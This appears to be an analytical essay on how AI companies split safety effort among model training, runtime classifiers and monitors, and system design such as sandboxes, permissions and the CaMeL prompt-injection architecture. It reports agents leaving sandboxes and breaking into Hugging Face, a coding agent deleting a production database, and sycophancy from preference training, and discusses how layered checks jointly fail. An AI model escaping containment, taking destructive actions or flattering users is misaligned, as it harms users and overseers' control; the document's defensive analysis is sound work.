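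Telling the models about the sandbox and giving them six written rules made them leave it 68 to 96 percent less often. Prompts fall outside the three layers, but this one was probably far cheaper than anything else in the test. Even with the prompt, Mythos 5 left its sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic, in its documentation for managed agents, tells customers that a model's behaviour is not a security control and advises them to limit network access to the destinations the agent needs.

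### The principle and cost of CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a system design that limits the damage from prompt injection without having to recognise the injected text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it separates an agent's decisions from the untrusted data it handles:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a plan.
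2. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It records where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before each use of a tool.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send private meeting notes to a colleague whose address is in a shared document. The privileged model writes the plan before the agent opens the document. The quarantined model then extracts the address, and the interpreter records its source. If an attacker has changed the address, the interpreter can refuse to send the notes, because the policy doesn't allow private data to go to an address from an untrusted document.

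This structure guarantees that injected text can't add a step to the plan or use a tool directly, however persuasive it is, and that data it has altered can't go anywhere the policy forbids. The guarantee depends on a sound policy and a correct interpreter. For example, a policy that treats every shared document as trusted would allow the changed address. The design also doesn't verify untrusted material, so a web page with false claims could still lead to a false summary.

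On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks and kept task performance comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of useful function "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. If that's right, the drawbacks of this kind of design could shrink, as those of classifiers did.

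Even a small share of lost tasks can cost more than building the safeguard. If a design takes *E* hours to build, prevents a share *u* of *N* tasks, and each lost task takes a person *h* hours, then the total cost is

*E* + *uNh*.

For example, a company might spend 10 days building a restricted agent that handles 20,000 tasks a year. If the restrictions prevent the agent from doing 3 percent of them, and an employee needs 15 minutes to do each one instead, employees would spend 150 hours a year on those tasks, or about 19 working days. That is nearly twice the engineering time in the first year, and it would recur every year, so a company that measured only its engineers' time would miss most of the staff time involved.

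Developers sometimes give up function deliberately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works through a user's accounts while they are away, can't trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves. Other actions, such as making a payment, need approval each time. Duet never has access to the user's passwords, which go directly to the browser in encrypted form. The bans rule out some tasks completely and the approvals take up users' attention, but hiding the passwords has almost no downside for users.

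Users of Claude Code approve nearly every approval prompt, so adding more may protect them very little. Isolation can reduce the number of prompts, because an agent in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network can do many things without asking.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and runtime checks mostly reduce the likelihood, and system design caps the damage. A test that counts only successful attacks therefore understates the benefit of system design. It counts the takeover of an agent that can read one folder the same as the takeover of an agent that can read all of a company's files.

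### Dividing a safety budget

Economic models of AI safety have mostly dealt with the total amount of safety effort. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that research would free up when it finishes. In Gan's baseline, the extra compute should come from customers alone if their share will exceed 63.5 percent once capability research is complete. Below that, some should come from capability research too. Moving compute from customers to safety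 research early lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75 to 51 percent. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither number is an estimate of the real risk. The model can help set the total for safety but not divide it among training, runtime checks and system design, because it treats safety research as a single activity that produces one stock of knowledge.

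The best division depends heavily on whether the layers fail in the same cases. If training and a runtime check each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases, and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 percent (0.10 × 0.10). If they miss exactly the same cases, the second layer adds nothing and the total stays at 10 percent. In between, with a correlation *ρ* between their misses, both miss

0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

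Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 1 percent to 3.7.

Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that its injection probes and action classifier work at different points, so an attack "has to defeat both independently to succeed". This means the attack has to get past each of them, not that their failures are statistically independent. If one model misses an attack, another with similar training may well miss it too. Attackers can also search for cases that both layers miss, which makes those cases more common in real attacks than in a random sample.

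Some evidence suggests that different kinds of check make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the probe and two classifiers scored about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak testing. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe took almost no computation to run. A company that already has one classifier may therefore get better value from adding a different kind of check than from adding another classifier.

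Repeated attacks on one system are far from independent. Against Opus 4.6's graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 25. But the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was only 78.6 percent, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

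Multiplying the model's miss rate by a check's average miss rate on all attacks assumes that the two fail independently. The result would be badly wrong if the attacks that fool the model are also the hardest for the check to catch. Tests with and without safeguards avoid this assumption because they measure how the check does on the attacks that get past the model. The safeguards missed about 2 percent of these attacks in Opus 4.8's browser test, but 73 percent in the Opus 4.6 test.

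Overlap between the layers' misses also determines which layer a developer should spend more on. Suppose training misses 10 percent of cases and a runtime check misses 5 percent. If the misses are independent, 0.5 percent of cases get past both layers, and reducing either layer's misses by a fifth lowers this to 0.4 percent. The developer should then pay for the cheaper improvement. But if training misses every case that the check misses, 5 percent of cases get past both. Cutting training's misses from 10 to 8 percent would achieve nothing if the check already stopped the newly caught cases. The developer would do better to improve the check, or to train the model specifically on the cases that get past it.

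A permission or a sandbox doesn't have to recognise a dangerous request, so it probably fails for reasons, such as a software bug or a wrong setting, that differ from those that make a model or a classifier fail. System design is therefore a promising place for a company with good training and a good classifier to spend more. The advantage shrinks if the agent looks for bugs, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, because the same persistence that overcomes its training also makes it more likely to find a flaw in the sandbox.

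## Why teams divide their effort as they do

Cost alone doesn't explain why a team would neglect runtime checks or system design. Some classifiers now add only about 1 percent to the compute for serving a model, and many permissions cost almost nothing to enforce. Other proposed explanations involve customers, the division of work between companies, measurement, rules, staff skills and competition. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of teams for their reasons, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Some of it better explains why teams spend little on safety overall than why they divide that spending unevenly.

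### Product value

Training a model on people's preferences can make it both safer and more useful, so even a developer that cares little about safety has a commercial reason to pay for this training. Customers mostly notice a runtime check when it gets in their way.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive and emotional conversations to a model designed to handle them with extra care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switches models one message at a time and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, many users, especially paying ones, were annoyed because they couldn't turn the system off and the switches were hard to notice. Retraining GPT-4o to be more careful might have annoyed them too, but it wouldn't have switched them away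 from their chosen model mid-conversation.

By default, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers responded by bypassing the checks altogether. A sandbox can prevent many of these interruptions, but Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

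The same product shows that a runtime check can also be good for business. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Keen programmers may be more likely to try a new mode, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. Any gain comes from replacing human approvals; compared with no checks at all, auto mode still adds delay and some false refusals. Commercial pressure therefore favours runtime checks that replace something more annoying over those that add a new interruption.

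Commercially useful training does not always improve safety. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings, a form of preference training, helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. If companies emphasize training because it improves their products, some of that training may do little for safety.

### Divided responsibility

A developer controls the model's weights and a deployer controls its permissions, so each can assume that the other will stop dangerous actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offered guardrails as optional modules and left customers to set them up. Seven of the 13 agents for business workflows had documented guardrail options but no documented sandbox or other containment.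 The researchers relied on public information and didn't test the agents, so some agents may have undocumented protections.

One of these products, HubSpot's Breeze, lets a business build an agent by filling in a template. Actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the OpenAI model underneath. Staufer and colleagues warn that in such cases no single company is clearly accountable.

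Four companies could have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, PocketOS held the credential, and Railway ran the API that accepted the command. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. On the user's machine, the agent found a long-lived access token that covered the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately, as it would for any script with a valid token. According to TechSpot, Railway had also been promoting coding agents to its customers.

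Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also recovered all of the customer's data, because it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but the summary may predate the recovery. Railway was able to add a good safeguard despite divided responsibility, but did so only after the damage.

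In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this reliance on others as a game. A developer chooses how safe to make a general-purpose model, and a deployer then adds safety for its own use. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

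For example, suppose each company earns 2 units of revenue per unit of final safety. If the cost is exactly the square of the safety added, each company's payoff is

2 × (final safety) − (safety it adds)².

| Minimum safety required by law | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Deployer must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
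| Developer must reach 1.1, deployer 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.39 | 3.16 |

In this example, the weak rule for deployers lowers safety from 2.0 to 1.6. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 1.6 regardless, so it earns more by adding nothing. Rules for both companies make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can count on the other's extra effort. The numbers are invented, and the example fixes the revenue split, which the companies bargain over in the full model. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules for deployers alone backfire in a wide range of settings, but their results are theoretical and don't draw on data about real companies.

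Their model shows how shared responsibility can reduce total effort, but it doesn't explain a tilt towards training either. It treats safety as a single quantity without layers, and the company that cuts back is the developer, the only one that can do much training.

Divided responsibility also can't explain gaps within one company. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI controlled the model, the sandbox and the monitors, but left out several checks it already had.

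### Measurement

Benchmarks make it easy to compare models. A set of permissions is specific to one company's systems, so a score for it would mean little elsewhere. So a manager who has to show progress or approve a release often has better numbers about the model than about the safeguards around it.

Staufer and colleagues found safety reports about the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. The researchers argue that documentation about the model alone can give regulators and buyers false assurance, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools and autonomy.

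Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases for frontier AI, which they think rely too heavily on tests at deployment. Aerospace engineers test the effect of bird strikes, but they argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development. If AI developers had to argue this way, they would need to justify their choice of isolation and permissions from the start, and a good test score would be only part of the case.

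Companies can measure whole systems when they want to, as Anthropic did when it attacked the same models with and without its browser safeguards. So the shortage of such measurements might be a result of low effort on runtime checks and system design as much as a cause of it. Benchmarks also can't explain much about how deployers divide their effort, since most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark.

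### Rules about release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that many developers' safety policies concentrated on tests before public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mostly endanger the customer, but a powerful AI model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. METR recommended testing models before widespread internal use, securing the weights and improving internal monitoring. The Hugging Face breach 18 months later supported METR's argument, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

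A company can pass a release review by adding a classifier, so a focus on release doesn't necessarily favour training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all 12 published policies included safeguards for deployed models, and 11 included protection of the weights. Nine set out when to run evaluations, and eight had conditions for halting development. The policies therefore covered runtime enforcement, but often only from release. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards against misuse before deployment and security controls during development. Only "Critical" capabilities require safeguards during development regardless of plans for release.

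California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further on internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice also agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, not only at release, and to continue developing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable.

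These provisions give developers a reason to examine internal risks, but don't require them to buy a monitor or build a stronger sandbox. A developer could respond to the Californian rule by improving its safeguards or just writing a more careful summary. The reporting duty also applies only to large developers, so it does little about a deployer that gives its agent too much access.

Rules may reflect companies' priorities more than shape them. Developers began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to more internal work after a breach, not because a law specifically required it.

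### Skills

Many frontier developers grew out of research groups, whose staff know how to design training experiments. Runtime enforcement and system design need security engineers and people who can keep large services running. A company with more researchers than security engineers may well look for a training solution first.

There is little direct evidence about why teams divide their effort as they do. Feakins and colleagues found that AI researchers had borrowed safety cases from industries such as nuclear power without adopting much of the underlying method. One published example gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but left out the argument that should connect the evidence to the claim. Such mistakes suggest that some AI researchers don't know safety engineering well. But safety engineering and computer security are different professions,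 so this doesn't show that developers lack security staff.

Anthropic was able to staff its spring 2026 security push with product engineers it already employed, which is evidence against a simple staff shortage. The response to OpenAI's June alert about ExploitGym suggests that specialist judgement may be harder to find at short notice.

Deployers tend to employ software engineers rather than alignment researchers, so the skills explanation correctly predicts that they will lean towards system design. But most deployers can't change a model's weights, so they would probably lean that way whatever their skills.

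### Competition

Competition can draw resources away from anything that doesn't improve the next product. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from February 2026, describes how OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to people close to the company, executives often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or granted them too little compute to test their ideas. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks.

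Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that were not tied to any single product. The two accounts could both be true if long-term work on language models uses most of the compute and researchers in other areas get very little.

The report covers research in general and doesn't give the share that goes to safety. The example closest to safety is that of Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users becoming attached to ChatGPT. They didn't say whether she lacked compute or whether the mission conflicted with the product.

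A shortage of compute credits could hurt training-time safety more than system design, because training experiments need chips and tightening a system's permissions doesn't. Competition alone therefore better explains why a safety budget would be small than why it would favour training. Competition could still shift effort towards training if the safety work that companies keep is mostly training that also improves the product.

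Companies sometimes hold back development despite competitive pressure. Anthropic stopped developing most new features during its spring security push, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August.

### Redwood's safety-usefulness model

In June 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published a model that helps to separate these explanations. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two ways to make a developer's AI safer. The developer can increase its safety budget, which means giving up more usefulness for safety, or it can get better safety techniques, which give more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

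Suppose a developer will give up at most 4 percent of its model's usefulness for safety. Extra safety training reduces usefulness by 1 percent and removes 30 units of risk, a classifier reduces it by 3 percent and removes another 30 units, and strict isolation reduces it by 5 percent and removes 40. The developer would choose training and the classifier, which together reach the limit. To add isolation, it would have to raise the limit to 9 percent. Alternatively, engineers might reduce the loss from the classifier to 1 percent and the loss from isolation to 2 percent, and the developer could then use all three within the original limit. Leaving out isolation may therefore be reasonable under a low limit, though the limit itself may be too low.

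Shlegeris thinks the model works well for a developer that shares his concerns but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is close behind. He thinks it also works when safety-minded employees can bargain for up to a fixed amount of concessions and choose the measures themselves. For the hurried developer, progress on capabilities can increase the safety budget, because once further capabilities work brings diminishing returns, the developer loses less by diverting some effort to safety. He expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread between companies.

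Shlegeris's model fails when a developer is mainly trying to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities. If employees complain without having thought much about the risks, the developer will choose whatever calms them with the least effort. Outside assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience. Legislators may require particular measures, which they have to choose in advance and partly by how easily outsiders can verify them. In such cases the developer has no general safety budget to spend on the most effective measures. Shlegeris thinks these cases may well be more important than the ones his model fits.

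In these terms, competition reduces the safety budget, and customers' annoyance makes runtime checks less attractive. Public benchmarks and rules fit this explanation less well. But outside pressure doesn't necessarily favour training. Shlegeris likes AI control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment. An assessor can plant bad actions to estimate how often a monitor misses them, but it is harder to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test would also do so when it didn't suspect it was being tested.

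Better safety techniques may not lead to safer systems if developers change their budgets in response. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a tool from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explores whether safety breakthroughs always make AI safer when developers compete. A developer that finds a cheaper safeguard could keep the extra safety or use it to justify releasing a more dangerous model, in which case the risk might not fall.

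### Work recorded under other names

Some of the apparent imbalance may come from how companies classify their spending. A company might budget for permissions under security, content filters under trust and safety, and sandboxes under infrastructure. Its "AI safety" budget would then cover mostly training and evaluation.

The AI Agent Index offers indirect evidence of why teams divide their effort as they do. It found that enterprise platforms define safety mainly as compliance and data security. Of the 30 agents, 15 had documentation that referred to an AI safety framework, while 25 had a documented compliance standard. HubSpot restricts its agents through tool permissions and user roles, which would look like ordinary access control in its accounts. Railway's 48-hour delay protects customers from mistakes by people as well as agents, so Railway could reasonably count it as product development.

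Counting other departments' work on restricting and checking AI agents as safety work could change the ratio a lot. For example, if a company's safety department spends $80 million on training and $20 million on runtime checks and system design, training gets 80 percent of the total. If other departments spend another $60 million on restricting and checking agents, including that money lowers training's share to 50 percent.

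However, companies also record safety training under other names, as Anthropic probably did in its compute figures. If the imaginary company spends another $80 million on training that improves both safety and usefulness, training's share rises again, to 67 percent. Nobody has measured either kind of misclassification across the industry, so correcting for both could raise or lower training's share.

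Misclassification also can't explain a missing safeguard. Better accounts wouldn't have given Railway's programming interface a delay, or OpenAI's ExploitGym tests a reasoning monitor.

### The case for favouring training

Developers may have good reason to put most of their effort into training, because trained behaviour carries over to every product that uses the model, whereas a permission that PocketOS tightens protects only PocketOS. Almost all the agents in the Index relied on three model families, so a few developers could make nearly all of those agents safer.

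Suppose 1,000 deployers use one model and face the same risk. Training that cuts the risk by 20 percent everywhere prevents as much expected harm as eliminating it at 200 deployers. A strict permission that removes 90 percent of the risk for each deployer who installs it prevents more harm than the training only if at least 223 deployers install it. The training also reaches careless deployers, who may need it most. Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents they examined.

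The same reach makes mistakes in training more serious. Staufer and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few models, a safety regression in one model can affect every product built on it. GPT-5.6's behaviour in coding tasks was one such regression. A deployer's own permissions would still apply after a regression like this.

Training also can't give a model all the information it needs about a particular company. Abdelwahab points out that an agent may not know which database a business depends on, or may be wrong about it. A model can learn to check before deleting anything, but PocketOS and Railway were much better placed to know which volume held live data.

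Safeguards other than training can also have a wide reach. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can run a classifier for every customer. Railway's delay on deleting volumes applies to any agent, whichever company trained the model. When developers or infrastructure providers build such checks and limits once for everyone, training loses much of its advantage in reach, though it keeps that advantage for open-weight models.

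The argument for training is strongest when a developer chooses between safer training and a safeguard that thousands of deployers would each have to install. It gives deployers little reason to neglect their own permissions, since the developer's training work takes none of their engineering time.
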